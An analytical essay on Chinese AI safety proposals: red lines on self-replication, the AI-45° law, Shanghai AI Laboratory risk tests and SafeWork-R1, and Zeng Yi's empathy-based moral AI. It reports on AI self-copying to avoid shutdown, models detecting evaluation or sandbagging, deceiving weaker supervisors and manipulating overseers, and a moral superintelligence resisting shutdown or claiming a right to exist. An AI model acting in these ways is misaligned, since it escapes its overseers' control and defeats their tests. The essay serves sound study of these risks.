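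The Beijing signatories wrote about what a system is *able* to do, so under their wording it does not matter whether a model was told to copy itself. People could still object that the model only followed instructions, and a model that copies itself on request is much less worrying than one that does so to avoid being switched off. An inspector could test for the more worrying case by giving no instruction, but the test may miss it if the model detects that it is being observed. Researchers at Fudan University have claimed that existing models have already crossed the replication line, but others dispute whether this kind of experiment can show that.

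Another disagreement is whether a red line applies to the model alone or to the model together with its security. In the test, the evaluator gives the model access to its own files, which a careful company would keep out of its reach. If the line covers the security too, the company can comply by improving the security. If it covers only the model, the company might have to make the model worse at ordinary computer work. An open-weight model has no such security, so the two readings are the same for its maker.

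The threshold is hard to set. Suppose that copying takes five steps: obtaining the files, renting a computer, moving the files there, starting the copy and paying to keep it running. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes all five in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its attempts. At 95% per step, it completes all five in 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the regulator forbids any model that succeeds more than half the time, a fairly modest improvement at each step can move a model from well below the limit to well above it. Judging single steps would give more warning, which is roughly the purpose of the "yellow lines" that Shanghai AI Laboratory uses alongside its red ones. But it would also catch many ordinary agents, since moving files and starting programs is part of their job.

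Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and asked some of them about the Beijing red line on copying and self-improvement. One, a forecaster, raised a more general objection, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. In the forecaster's example, a developer could train the model to refuse to rent a computer. The model would pass the test but remain nearly as dangerous, because a criminal could rent the computer for it. A vague rule avoids this problem, but a company could then argue that it had not broken the rule.

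A developer that checks its own model knows it best, but also has the most to lose from a failure. A national regulator is more independent, but might go easy on a domestic company that is competing with foreign ones. The Beijing signatories proposed an international audit of each country's regulations, but not of its models. The Global Call's organisers want to go further and create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect systems from any country. Governments would then have to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable technology. One company researcher told Field and his co-authors that checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and others thought that enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. Seventeen of the 25 people interviewed also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their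 own use, so inspectors who examined only published models would miss the most important ones.

The consequence could follow any of the three patterns the scientists have suggested: shutting down every copy (Oxford), losing access to foreign markets (Beijing) or delaying release (London). Delay is the easiest to impose but the least useful if the danger arises inside the company, before release. Exclusion from markets punishes a whole country for one developer's conduct, and might not trouble a country with a large market of its own. Shutting down every copy fits the danger best, but it is hardest to do with the models the rule is meant to stop, which are those that are good at copying themselves.

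The requirement of "explicit human approval" is difficult to apply at every stage. Cloud companies already start extra copies of a model automatically when demand rises, under a general permission given months earlier. If that permission counts as approval, almost any system could comply, but requiring a person to approve each copy would disrupt ordinary business. The question is more serious for self-improvement. A company could let AI systems design their successors and have a manager sign at the end, and it is unclear whether the Beijing signatories would accept that as "approval and assistance".

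Field and colleagues found their participants divided over red lines, although 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, so some of those with doubts took the danger seriously. The sample is small and self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and hardly any of them work in China. One participant, who had worked at a leading AI company, called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another thought that red lines would hold back useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. The Beijing signatories had anticipated the problem of drawing them too late, and wanted methods for testing the lines before there was any real risk of crossing them.

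Almost all the participants favoured transparency, such as having companies report how much of their research AI systems are doing. This overlaps with the Chinese scientists' position, because registration, audits and incident reports have been part of the IDAIS proposals since Oxford. Reporting is also easier to adjust as the technology changes, which should appeal to Xue Lan. However, a government that learned from a report that a model could copy itself would still have to decide whether to stop the developer. If it had not settled this beforehand, it would have to decide under pressure from a company that had already spent money developing the model.

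## The position that safety and capability must advance together

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed the AI-45° law, under which developers should improve safety as fast as capability, with no upper limit on capability. A red line, by contrast, marks where a developer must stop, but not how much safety work the developer should have done by then. Zhou worked for IBM in the United States for more than a decade and later led AI at the online retailer JD.com. According to Logogram, he says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but he began to speak publicly about safety more recently.

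### The line and the danger below it

Yang, Lu and colleagues set out the proposal in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), with Zhou as the last of four authors. Their graph plots capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A developer who improves only capability moves right and ends up below the 45° line, with powerful systems that nobody has made safe.

They think the whole field is already in that state, which they call "crippled AI". They blame the habit of building a model first and fixing faults as people find them, because each fix tends to cover only one kind of attack. For example, a defence against doctored pictures in image recognition does not easily carry over to speech.

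The red lines lie in the lower right of the graph, where capability far exceeds safety. Yang and colleagues took the dangers there from the list the IDAIS scientists drew up in Beijing. A yellow line gives earlier warning. Models that have not reached it need only basic testing, while those beyond it need stricter checks and safeguards.

The Beijing list forbids a system that can copy itself without human approval, however safe it is in other respects. On the graph, a system with great capability and equally great safety sits on the 45° line and does not cross a red line. Zhou's version of the red lines is therefore more permissive, at least on paper.

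*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) also allows some flexibility "within a defined range" but never defines the range. *R²AI* (2025), which builds on the law, accepts temporary deviations but warns that letting safety lag behind capability for long raises the risk of catastrophic misalignment. It also warns that letting safety get ahead of capability "may unnecessarily stall innovation", a concern that few of the scientists who fear extinction would share.

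### What counts as 45 degrees

If a developer's capability score rises by 40 points in a year and its safety score by 10, its path climbs at about 14° (the angle whose tangent is 10/40), well short of the 45° the law calls for. If the safety scale is then redrawn so that each old point counts as four, safety has risen by 40 and the same models have climbed at exactly 45°. Rescaling can turn any path on which both scores rise into a 45° path, so without a fixed unit the law rules out only developers whose safety does not improve at all.

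Yang and colleagues give no unit for either axis, and no agreed unit exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies' safety frameworks define risk tiers and thresholds differently and leave different margins between test results and thresholds.

Capability has a better candidate measure than safety, which has no unit equivalent to the hour. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Zhou's laboratory, cites an estimate that this length doubles about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's own figure for the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

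Percentage scores on safety tests are a poor measure of progress, because the same gain can mean very different reductions in failures. A model that improves from 90% to 99% cuts its failures from 10 in 100 to 1, while one that makes the same nine-point gain from 50% to 59% still fails 41 times in 100.

A unit based on expected harm would make more sense. One step to the right would mean that the worst failure could do ten times as much damage, and one step up would mean that such a failure is a tenth as likely. A system that could do $1 million of damage, with a chance of 1 in 100 each year, has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If its successor could do $10 million of damage, the chance must fall to 1 in 1,000 to keep the expected loss the same. On this graph, expected losses stay constant along a 45° path and grow along a flatter one. But to use it, a regulator would have to estimate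 the chance of a failure that has never happened, in a system that might behave differently during tests. Nobody can do that reliably, so the missing unit is not just an oversight in one paper.

The law is also unclear about whether safety and capability must improve at the same rate or reach the same level. A developer with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 40 could add 20 points to each and still be 40 points below the 45° line. To reach the line, it would have to improve safety faster than capability for a while or hold capability constant. Yang and colleagues place the danger below the line and say that safety lags far behind, so their graph implies that safety should now grow faster than capability.

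### The Causal Ladder

To show how safety could catch up, Yang and colleagues sort safety techniques into a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". They adapted it from the American computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three kinds of question about cause and effect: association (do patients who take a drug recover more often?), intervention (what would happen if doctors gave it to everyone?) and counterfactuals (would a patient who recovered have done so without it?).

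| Rung | Pearl's counterpart | An example of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Association | Supervised fine-tuning: developers train the model on questions paired with answers that reflect human values |
| Intervenable | Intervention | Mechanistic interpretability: researchers alter features inside the model and observe how its behaviour changes |
| Reflectable | Counterfactuals | Value reflection: the model examines its own choices and revises its understanding of what people value |

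The analogy with Pearl's ladder fits best on the middle rung, because researchers who alter part of a model and watch the result are intervening in Pearl's sense. It fits the other rungs loosely, since Pearl's ladder ranks the questions a reasoner can answer, whereas this one mostly ranks what developers do to a model. Logogram points out that the paper puts machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data, on the bottom rung and learning from human feedback on the middle one, although both often amount to further training. Mechanistic interpretability is also more a research goal than a finished tool.

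The top rung is the most ambitious and the hardest to trust. It includes world models, which a system uses to predict the consequences of its actions. These could help a well-aligned system avoid accidents, but they would help a misaligned one plan around its supervisors. Reflection has the same weakness, since a system with the wrong values might judge its own conduct by them. So progress on this rung makes a system safer only if its values are already roughly right, but makes it more capable in any case.

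Alongside the ladder, the authors define five levels of trustworthiness:

1. **Perception:** the system gathers and interprets information accurately.
2. **Reasoning:** people can follow and check its steps.
3. **Decision-making:** its actions, including those in the physical world, are timely, explained and consistent with human values.
4. **Autonomy:** it regulates itself when it works alone.
5. **Collaboration:** it works openly and stably with people and other AI systems.

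The levels are useful as a list of what each new ability requires. An agent that runs for days needs the fourth level, while a chatbot that only answers questions has little need of it. The levels are less useful for placing a model on the graph. The 2024 paper put most language models at the first level and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at the second, because o1 reviewed safety policies while it reasoned. That placement reflects how OpenAI designed o1 and is weak evidence of how often it behaved safely.

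### The laboratory's tests of existing models

In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. It replaces the angle with thresholds, which are easier to apply. Assessors consider a model's deployment setting, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible, then place it in one of three zones for each risk. Developers may release a green model routinely, with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers must suspend "development and/or deployment" of a red model until they have reduced the risk. Under this wording, a company can suspend only deployment and go on training a dangerous model in private.

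The laboratory applied the framework to 18 models from China, the United States and France, and published the results in July 2025 as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. No model entered a red zone.

| Risk | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
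| Strategic deception and scheming | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The laboratory also found that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. This supports Zhou's complaint better than the zones do, because it means safety fell on some measures as capability rose.

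The framework requires controlled deployment in the yellow zone, but 13 of the 18 models were open-weight, so anyone could already download them. Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai address this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the second version of the framework. They keep the red and yellow lines but want developers of open-weight models to act on warning signs earlier, because developers will have fewer ways to intervene after release.

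Their argument exposes another difficulty with the 45° graph. A model might score 70 for both capability and safety on its maker's servers, where the company can block dangerous requests. Once the company publishes the weights, a user might strip out the safeguards and reduce safety to 30 while capability stays at 70. The same model then has two positions on the graph, so safety cannot be a property of the model alone. But Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is surprising, since a maker that publishes a model gives up the power to shut it down.

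The February 2026 update by Liu and colleagues covers 13 newer models and tests both risks and ways to reduce them. A new training method reduced the models' susceptibility to persuasion by up to 62% without harming their general abilities. But agents that stored memories and built their own tools could pick up unsafe habits, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. A model could also become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1–5% of its training examples were flawed. So safety may keep up with capability on one risk and fall behind on another, which a single safety axis would not show.

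The green result for cyber offence soon no longer described the best models. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the indices on Concordia's risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### SafeWork-R1 and "making safe AI"

Zhou has described his aim as a shift from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", meaning that developers would build safety into a system from the start instead of adding protections once it is finished. His main example is a model that the laboratory released in July 2025 and described in *SafeWork-R1* (2025).

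The laboratory started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that handles text and images. It first trained the model on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The reinforcement learning focused first on general ability, then on ability and safety together. Later stages trained the model to reason more briefly, search for information and indicate its confidence. Separate models called verifiers scored the answers for safety, values and knowledge.

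| Measure (%) | Original model | SafeWork-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of four tests | 63.4 | 89.2 | +25.8 |
| Values, average of two tests | 49.9 | 64.9 | +15.0 |
| General ability, average of five tests | 61.2 | 68.9 | +7.7 |
| Following instructions, one test | 86.3 | 74.9 | −11.4 |
| Harmless answers under multi-turn attack | 60.6 | 90.2 | +29.6 |

These are large gains, and they count against the common belief that developers must sacrifice ability to gain safety. The laboratory says they achieve the AI-45° law. Taken literally, a rise of 25.8 points in safety and 7.7 in general ability is a slope of about 73°. Including the instruction-following test in the average for general ability cuts that gain to about 4.6 points and raises the slope to 80°. The laboratory seems to mean only that both scores rose. It also says the 11.4-point fall in instruction following is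 not a significant drop, which is hard to accept when it presents a 7.7-point rise as substantial.

The figure for attacks needs particular caution because the safety verifier that guided SafeWork-R1's training also judged its answers in that test. The model may partly have learned to give answers that the verifier scores well. The researchers read some of the conversations and found that the verifier sometimes gave harmful answers low scores for harm, which they acknowledged as a limit of the method.

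The safety tests also have little to do with loss of control. They measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers innocent ones and notices hazards in a picture. The laboratory reports that SafeWork-R1 never used deceptive strategies in a study with 237 valid participants, but the participants were chatting with it about subjects such as self-harm, discrimination and fairness. The study gives almost no information about whether a model would hide its aims from its developers. Finding that out would require the kind of tests in the risk framework.

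Logogram objects that SafeWork-R1's training does not differ fundamentally from the standard training of advanced language models. Researchers who work on safety by design usually look for new architectures that people can interpret, or for mathematical guarantees about behaviour. SafeWork-R1 has neither. It also began as another company's finished model, and the laboratory raised its general ability before training it for safety, so the approach looks closer to making an existing AI safe than to building one that is safe by design. Still, training for safety and capability together may work better than adding safety at the end, even with ordinary methods.

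Other SafeWork projects, on checking AI-written code, reducing false statements and using computing power efficiently, are mostly less relevant to catastrophic risks. Logogram still regards the laboratory as one of the most active centres of AI safety research in China. Zhou has backed his proposal with staff and money, which few heads of model-building laboratories have done.

### Level with capability or ahead of it

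For Zeng Yi and the other signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement, keeping safety level with capability is not enough.

The risk framework narrows the disagreement, since Zhou's laboratory would also stop at a red line. The remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. Under the framework, developers continue until tests reveal a danger, whereas under the statement they may not begin until they can show that it is safe to do so. The two rules give similar results when tests are reliable. The results differ if a model can hide its abilities, and the laboratory itself tests for models that underperform on purpose.

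The case for Zhou's approach is that safety researchers need capable models to study. The SafeWork-R1 paper attributes its success partly to starting with a model that was already strong. People could not have learned to supervise a model's written reasoning before models reasoned in writing. Zhou's law, like red lines, also suits companies that do not want to fall behind and a government that speaks of balancing development and security.

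This case is strong as long as people can recover from mistakes, but it weakens once a failure could kill everyone, as the expected-harm version of the graph shows. The possible damage can then grow no further, so keeping expected losses constant means keeping the probability of such a failure constant too. If each new generation of AI carried an independent 1% risk of extinction, the total risk would be about 10% after ten generations and 63% after a hundred. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total would never exceed 2%. Anyone who believes that AI could cause extinction therefore has a reason to want safety to advance faster than capability, even if the two start out level.

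*R²AI* tolerates temporary deviations, but these are harder to justify near that point. If a chatbot's safeguards lag for six months, its developer can fix them, but six months might be too long for a system that could escape human control. The law would be more persuasive if the permitted gap shrank as capability rose. Yang and colleagues come close to this when they say that red-line dangers are likely to increase as AI approaches human-level intelligence, but they keep the slope of their line constant.

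Recursive self-improvement would be the hardest case for the law. According to AI Safety in China, a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026 covered it along with open-weight models, and Zhou spoke there alongside Xue Lan and Yoshua Bengio. If AI systems designed their successors within weeks, safety work that relies on human judgement could not keep pace. Developers could let AI do the safety research as well, but they would then be trusting systems they had not yet checked. Otherwise, keeping safety level with capability would mean slowing capability to the speed at which people can check it, and in practice Zhou would be asking for much the same thing as Zeng.

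## The position that a safe superintelligence needs its own moral sense

Keeping safety level with capability works only while people can check what AI systems do, and Zeng Yi doubts that anyone could check a superintelligence. He thinks it would be safe only if it cared about people of its own accord. He told People's Daily, in China Daily's translation, that risks "can only be minimized when AI evolves from being ethically compliant to having morality". A moral AI, in Zeng's sense, would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself instead of complying with values that its developers impose on it.

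The idea is neither new nor unique to Zeng. Zeng (2020) presented symbiosis as an aim for AI in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, two years before ChatGPT. Gonier and Adduci (2023) argued separately in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* that machines need empathy to make moral decisions, and that researchers should model it on the brain. Zeng's group has also built small systems to test the idea.

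### Oversight and its limits

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out the programme in the most detail in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. They rule out human feedback for superintelligence and also doubt two methods that other researchers hope will replace it. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, for example by debating each other in front of a human judge. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model trains a stronger one. Researchers have used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, which brought out much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and his colleagues argue that a stronger model could deceive its supervisor without being noticed, and that a superintelligence might have no motive to keep learning from a weaker one.

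More fundamentally, they object that a system trained on dos and don'ts does not know what the rules are for. For example, a household robot may have learned never to break its owner's property. If a child falls into a large water vat and smashing the vat is the only way to save the child, obeying the rule would be wrong. Developers could add an exception, but they cannot foresee every such case, whereas a system that cared about the child would not need one.

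Zeng still wants outside control. He and his co-authors would leave the final decision with people, keep red lines that the system may not cross, and use automated tools to find where its values depart from human ones. They would also have people set the priorities in moral dilemmas, because a machine's idea of justice might not match what people want. The moral sense is meant to address failures that supervision does not prevent. They think developers must start work on it now, while they can still control AI, much as parents teach a child.

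### From a sense of self to moral choice

Zeng believes that a machine can think only if its builders give it a sense of self. He cites René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", but Descartes used that sentence to prove that he existed. It does not follow that anything that thinks must have a model of itself.

The biological argument is better. Zeng and colleagues draw on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the care that mammals give their young, which over time extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. Fear of separation and pleasure in company and approval helped to sustain these bonds. Maternal care is an encouraging precedent, because a mother serves the interests of a much weaker being that cannot control her. But natural selection favoured mothers who cared for their young, and nothing comparable favours machines that care for people unless developers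 arrange it.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence*, describe small versions of the abilities that lead from a self to moral conduct. Simplified a little, the sequence is:

1. The system learns a model of its own body. In one experiment, three identical robots moved at random in front of a mirror. Each found its own reflection by comparing the movements it predicted with those its camera recorded, and when a laser marked a robot's head, the robot touched the spot.
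2. The system distinguishes itself from others and works out what they know. A red robot watched as a toy ladybug went into a yellow box and then, while a screen blocked a blue robot's view, into a green one. The red robot inferred that the blue one still believed the toy was in the yellow box. Psychologists give similar tests to young children.
3. The system shares another's state. When it is in distress, connections strengthen between the artificial neurons that represent the distress and those that represent its outward signs. The same signs in another system then set off its own distress neurons.
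4. The system chooses to help. Helping the other ends the shared distress, which acts as a reward, so training strengthens the habit of helping.

Zeng and colleagues want developers to build AI systems with both cognitive empathy, or theory of mind, which means working out what someone believes, and affective empathy, which means sharing what someone feels. They want both because they acknowledge that an AI system could use theory of mind to deceive and manipulate its overseers.

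A separate study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), supports the distinction. Its simple simulated agents had to keep their own internal states in balance and could share food. They shared it reliably only when the researchers linked one agent's internal state to its partner's. Perceiving the partner's need did not produce sharing. The result is partly built into the design, because linking the states means that a partner's hunger also disturbs the agent's own balance.

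The highest level of self that Zeng describes includes an identity, values, goals and long-term planning. If Logogram has read Zhang Bo correctly, this is roughly the kind of consciousness that Zhang fears most. Zeng would answer that such a self is dangerous without empathy and may develop in a superintelligence whether or not anybody intends it.

### The rescue experiments

In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (2024), Zhao, Feng and colleagues tested whether an agent that shares another's distress will help it. Zeng is the paper's corresponding author. Agent A first explores a grid, where danger causes distress and turns its colour from green to red. It then gets a task worth 10 points and loses one point for each step. Agent B wanders into danger and turns red. Agent A can rescue B by going to another square, but the detour lowers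 its own score.

The researchers varied A's empathy by damping its distress neurons. At 95% empathy, A rescued B in every round once training had settled. At 70% it did so in five to nine rounds out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 20% or below in none. Agents with intermediate empathy helped less often when the rescue square was farther away.

Agent A's total reward is the reward for its task plus an empathic reward for relieving the shared distress. A begins to help once the empathic reward exceeds 47.3% of the total, or about 9 points against a task reward of 10. A's willingness to give up task reward, which the researchers call altruism, therefore depends on settings they chose. They gave the empathic reward extra weight on the principle that an agent should never be indifferent to others in distress.

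The same paper compares the method with others in a game with three agents and ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4. The group gains 14 points and the agent that clears the drift gains only 2, so each agent scores higher if another one does it.

| Method | Snowdrifts cleared, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (DQN) | 4.28 |
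| Empathic DQN, which estimates another agent's situation from its own experience | 4.59 |
| Agents that dislike unequal outcomes | 6.2 |
| Agents that share their rewards | 6.71 |
| The model of Zhao and colleagues | 8.5 |

An ordinary method, sharing rewards among agents, also did well here, clearing almost 80% as many drifts as the empathic agents did. Zhao and colleagues also tried the model on two small humanoid robots. When a person bent one robot's arm, the other called out "Stop it!" The researchers had fed the injured robot's joint signals directly to the other robot, so it did not need to recognise the injury by sight.

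Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based their task on a Chinese story about the boy Sima Guang, who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. An agent on a seven-by-five grid earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It gets no reward for saving anyone and no penalty for breaking vats.

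The agent has to find other reasons to do so. Alongside the real task, it learns how good each situation would be under many randomly generated reward schemes. Because the agent can itself fall into a vat and get stuck, it learns from experience that being stuck is bad under nearly all of them. Suppose each square paid a random amount between 0 and 1 per step. A trapped agent could expect 0.5 on average, while one free to walk to the best of 20 squares could expect about 0.95. The agent then applies the same estimates to the other figure's position. For each possible action *a*, its empathic reward is

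R_emp = average over all schemes of [Q(other's position, *a*) − Q(other's position, doing nothing)],

where Q is the estimated value. Smashing the vat frees the other figure and so scores well. A second term, R_nse, penalises actions that reduce the value of the agent's own situation compared with doing nothing, which discourages needless breakage. Up to a scaling factor, the total is R_env − αR_nse + βR_emp, where R_env is the reward for the real task and the researchers choose the weights α and β.

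The table gives the rate of rescue in the last 100 training rounds for the four layouts in which someone is trapped.

| Layout | Task reward only | With breakage penalty | With empathy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied vat on the shortest route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Occupied vat to one side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped layout | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Rescue that needs a detour | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

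With both terms, the agent saved the trapped figure almost every time and generally left empty vats alone. But it values something closer to others' freedom of movement than to their welfare, so it would presumably try to free a person who had shut the bedroom door to sleep. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism does not depend on understanding human morality and that the environment is still too simple.

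In both experiments, designers decided from outside how much the agent would care. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the source of one of the comparison methods, makes this explicit by separating empathy, or understanding another agent's situation, from ethics, or deciding how to act on that understanding. It leaves ethics to a "selfishness" setting. Zeng could reply that evolution and upbringing also set human empathy from outside, and nobody thinks it less real for that. His argument depends on whether empathy carries over to situations its designers did not foresee. The agent in the vat experiment learned to help without any reward for rescue, which is slight evidence that it can, though only within the kind of puzzle the researchers built.

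### Knowing good and doing good

Zeng's comparison of an untrained model to a mind without good or evil is based on the first of four sentences in which Wang Yangming summed up his thought. In the second, good and evil appear once intentions stir or, in Zeng's version, once human data comes in. The third is about knowing good and evil, which Zeng takes to be the aim of alignment by human feedback. The fourth is about doing good and removing evil, which he calls the ultimate challenge for superintelligence.

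Wang also taught that knowing and acting are one. For him, a son who can recite his duties but neglects his parents does not know those duties. A language model might pass every written ethics test and still deceive its operators when it has something to gain, and Wang would say it did not know that deception was wrong. This standard is useful because testers who apply it would look at what a system does under pressure rather than how well it discusses morality.

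The comparison does not hold for the source of moral knowledge. Wang thought that everyone is born with it and has to clear away the selfish desires that obscure it. An untrained network has no such knowledge, so its builders would have to put it there. Wang's philosophy describes the result Zeng wants, but engineers can learn little from it about how to produce that result.

### The ants and the values of their neighbours

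Zeng has said that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. At the April 2026 panel, Senator Sanders read out the rest of that remark, in which Zeng asked why a superintelligence should treat humans with kindness if humans cannot treat other forms of life that way. Zeng concluded that the biggest obstacle to coexistence lies in humans, not AI. According to the transcript in Pekingnology, the computer scientist David Krueger had cited the treatment of animals as a sign of what could happen to people. Zeng disagreed, and saw an opportunity for people to become more humane and so teach AI to be "super altruistic".

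Treating weaker creatures better could influence a superintelligence in two ways. AI learns from records of what people do, so better conduct would give it better examples. But those records already contain a great deal of writing in favour of kindness, along with the slaughter of billions of animals a year, and nobody knows which a superintelligence would follow. Better conduct could also give a superintelligence a principled reason to treat humans well, but that would persuade only a system that already cared about moral consistency. The ant comparison therefore does not replace the moral sense that Zeng wants to build, and the second argument depends on that moral sense.

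Zeng and colleagues also discuss Bostrom's observation that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. They point out that gorillas had no effective way to shape human behaviour, whereas humans can shape the machines they build. This answers the objection that ants did not design us, and implies that humans have a duty to use their influence while it lasts.

Zeng wants people and AI both to adjust their values, which he calls co-alignment, whereas most accounts of alignment expect only the machine to adjust. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which he wrote with Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang, starts from the expectation that people will probably no longer be the most intelligent beings. It has three sets of principles. People should respect life, show empathy, respect the privacy of AI and accept responsibility for what they create. AGI and superintelligence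 should be altruistic, ensure safety and accept mechanisms that constrain them. Both sides should respect each other's rights, trust each other and work together. The principles apply only to AI that has reached AGI, because weaker systems could not take part in designing them.

Stuart Russell has suggested that AI aligned with human values would therefore show an appropriate concern for animals, but Zeng thinks current human values are not good enough to copy. There is some historical support for his view, since a machine that had faithfully adopted the values of most governments in 1750 would have defended slavery. Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, makes a similar proposal in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Xia would replace value alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition.

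If human values can change along with the AI's, agreement between them does not show how people came to agree. Suppose that people today do not want AI to decide prison sentences, an advanced system thinks it should, and in ten years everyone agrees with the system. People may have learned that it judges more fairly, or it may have worn down their resistance. Human and machine values would match in both cases. Co-alignment would need a further rule about which kinds of influence are legitimate, and the published principles are too general to provide one.

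In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng wrote that aligning AI with humans is easier than aligning humans with the future, because human minds evolve much more slowly. He and his co-authors concede that nothing guarantees AGI will live in harmony with people, and that failure on either side would mean failure overall. If human reform takes generations and superintelligence takes decades, that difference in pace is another reason for the delay Zeng has called for.

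### Would a moral machine be safe?

Zhao and colleagues' model has only about 16,000 parameters, while the Alibaba model that Zhou Bowen's laboratory used for SafeWork-R1 has about 72 billion, or 4.5 million times as many. In the experiments, agent A learns of B's feelings through a single signal that is either on or off. Engineers who test a small wing in a wind tunnel know how the forces on it scale up to an aircraft, but nobody has a comparable law for empathy. The researchers can still argue that a small model is the right place to isolate a mechanism.

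Large models provide a little evidence on Zeng's theory. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that safety training makes models much less likely to claim to have minds. When the researchers suppressed such claims in early models, the models also did worse on tests of understanding other people's minds, as Zeng's theory would predict. This pattern changed in newer models, so the link between self and understanding of others may not last. Claiming to have a mind is also different from having the self-model Zeng describes.

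Even if empathy did scale up, it is biased in people, who feel more for relatives and members of their group than for strangers, and more for one visible child than for a thousand in a statistic. Empathy also makes people easy to exploit. Zhao and colleagues tested this by letting agent B fake distress half the time. Over ten trials, agent A made 124 useful rescues and 63 useless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. They then had A check B's signals against B's surroundings, so that cognitive empathy corrected affective empathy. A was no longer fooled and reached its goal in all ten trials. They admit that the deception was crude and that a subtler one would be harder to stop. To address bias more broadly, they propose that people set the priorities when interests conflict, which leaves the hardest moral questions to the outside supervision that Zeng expects to fail.

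It would also be hard to tell whether a system was truly altruistic. In the vat experiment, the agent with no empathy rescued the trapped figure 98.7% of the time in one layout because the vat stood in its way. The researchers exposed its motive by moving the vat. Varying the situation until good and bad motives lead to different behaviour is a sound method, but it could fail if a system recognised the tests and behaved well in all of them. Zeng's programme includes tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, which might help, though researchers cannot yet reliably read a large model's motives.

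The rescue experiment also doesn't show whether agent A cares about B or only about its own discomfort. A gains when B's signal of distress stops, and rescuing B is the only way to stop it in the grid. A more capable system might have easier options, such as painting B green, looking away or turning off its own distress neurons. In 1981 Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied the same question in people by having participants watch a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks. Those who felt more empathy for her tended to offer to take her place even when they could leave. Zeng's group could run a similar test by giving agent A an easy way to stop seeing B.

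Perhaps the hardest objection is that a machine with a real moral sense might overrule its makers. The experiments already contain a mild example, because the agents interrupt their assigned task to help someone. That is admirable when the task is reaching a square on a grid, but a superintelligence that believed its work was saving thousands of lives would have a moral reason to resist being switched off, and it might be wrong about the lives. Zeng signed the first IDAIS statement, which demanded that developers be able to shut down a dangerous system and all its copies. Yet Zeng and colleagues also expect superintelligence to ask for rights, including a right to exist, and they include "Existence Protection" among their principles for it. It is hard to see how developers could keep the power to shut a system down while respecting its right to exist if the two conflicted. *The Possibility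 of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), which also favours giving AI something like an ego, lists self-preservation and acquiring resources among the tendencies to watch for.

Zeng's side has a serious reply: an obedient superintelligence is only as safe as the person who gives it orders. It would help a terrorist or a dictator as readily as anyone else, while a moral one might refuse. His programme tries to get the benefits of both by combining a moral sense with red lines that people enforce. This could work while people can still enforce the red lines. After that, safety would depend on whether the moral sense was right, and developers would have had to get it right before anyone could test it in a system that powerful.

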